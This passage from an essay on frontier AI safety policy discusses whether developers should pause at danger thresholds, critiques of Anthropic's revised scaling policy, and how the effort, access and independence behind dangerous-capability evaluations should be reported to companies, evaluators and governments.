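Waiting looks less safe if other developers continue. Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its closest rival and pauses for a year. If the rival keeps its pace, it will end the year nine months ahead. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that lead is 0.75 points, which is half the distance in the worked example between the elicited capability at which a model becomes useful (8.5) and the danger level (10).

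Anthropic made a similar argument to justify rewriting its policy in 2026. It said that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research and the world may become less safe.

Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a company cannot show that a risk is low but also cannot convince others that it is high. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its protections because its argument for rating one risk as low had become too weak. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company pausing alone in this zone would mostly look alarmist.

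He also thinks strict consequences distorted the company's risk assessment. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state attackers at its highest thresholds, and Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that protection in time without a pause, possibly lasting years, or something with a similar effect. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements.

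Williams and Freund accept that the collective problem is real and prefer an honest policy to a promise that nobody will keep. But they think dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign of danger, whereas a report that admits high risk but still justifies deployment would not cause the same reaction. They add that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

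The blogger Zvi is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He objects that the new policy has no gate before deployment and lets Anthropic judge whether its own safety argument is strong. He also notes that its table of commitments omits the situation he considers most likely, in which Anthropic has no clear lead and a strong competitor has worse safety measures. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disputes the premise that political will is outside the company's control, and argues that developers should help create it by saying publicly that a pause is possible and desirable.

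Karnofsky did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's pause six months later is at least a partial counterexample, but it followed the Hugging Face break-in as well as a threshold, so it may be weak evidence of what a developer would do without an incident.

What is lost by waiting is relevant to what a developer should do after a model crosses a threshold, but it gives no reason to assume a weaker attacker. If a company assumes a weaker attacker because it would lose too much by stopping, readers of its report can't tell that it has accepted a risk. It would be more honest to assume a realistic attacker, report that the model has crossed the threshold, and argue openly for proceeding. Karnofsky makes the related point that candid reports are easier to write when they don't automatically trigger extreme consequences. Zvi's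 objection still applies, since a threshold with no consequences may change nothing. A developer could commit in advance to smaller steps, such as closing the fine-tuning service or imposing a quota.

### Who should check the assumed effort

The reliability of a threshold that refers to a realistic attacker depends on how well evaluators imitate that attacker, and outsiders often know little about how they did so. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight companies reported about particular models. It found no mention of elicitation methods for the models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. OpenAI listed scaffolding and special training for GPT-5 but did not say which tests had used them.

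Better reporting would be an easy first step. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask companies to state the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation techniques and the number of runs. Where details could help an attacker, the company would give them to an independent body and publish that body's statement. The standard covers the quality of the report, not the test, so a company could meet it by accurately describing a weak test.

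A company that reports on its own models is also "grading its own homework", in Williams and Freund's phrase. Independent evaluators have less of a conflict of interest, but they often have little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The AI Office considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests.

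Five evaluators with 20 working days each may put in much less effort than an attacker would. For its security rules, the AI Office describes a non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. If "several" means four, that is about 800 working days, compared with the evaluators' 100. The description is of a break-in at a company, not of eliciting capabilities from a stolen model, but it shows that a rule can specify an actor's staff, time and money. Evaluators could then report how far their own effort fell short.

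Access limits what evaluators can verify as well. Charnock and colleagues define three levels:

- AL1 allows evaluators to query the model and gives them minimal information about it.
- AL2 adds limited access to the model's internals and substantial information.
- AL3 gives full access, including fine-tuning, and comprehensive information.

An evaluator would need something close to AL3 access to check an assumption about thieves who retrain the model. But that evaluator could leak secrets or misuse a helpful-only version of the model, so the developer has to consider its access too. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators work through a controlled interface without handing over the weights.

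Making an assessment independent also takes effort. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information. Karnofsky says Anthropic has struggled to find reviewers without conflicts of interest, partly because many of its employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the non-profits that might do the reviews.

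A government is better placed to judge whether a test matches a foreign state's effort, because it may know that state's methods and can protect company secrets. Bowen and colleagues want to require companies to disclose results from tests with and without safeguards to approved government bodies. Companies would disclose different information to different verifiers.

| | Company | Independent evaluator | Government body |
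|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Tokens, attempts and fine-tuning budget for each test | Its own budget, and whether scores were still rising at the limit | Whether relevant states could spend much more |
| Staff time | Working days and expertise | Days with the model, and who set the deadline | Days spent checking |
| Techniques | Methods used, with sensitive details given privately | Methods it added, and what they gained | Whether secret methods would change the verdict |
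| Access | Model version and active safeguards | Level of access, missing information and any company veto over publication | What it received and what the company withheld |

Zvi acknowledges the worry that a government with an arbitrary veto over releases could use it as leverage against companies. But a government can check a company's elicitation effort without having a veto. A government institute could publish a finding that a company's test fell well short of the attacker it claimed to represent, and leave the release decision to the company or a separate regulator. Karnofsky, however, expects government agencies to be reluctant to comment publicly on a particular company's practices.
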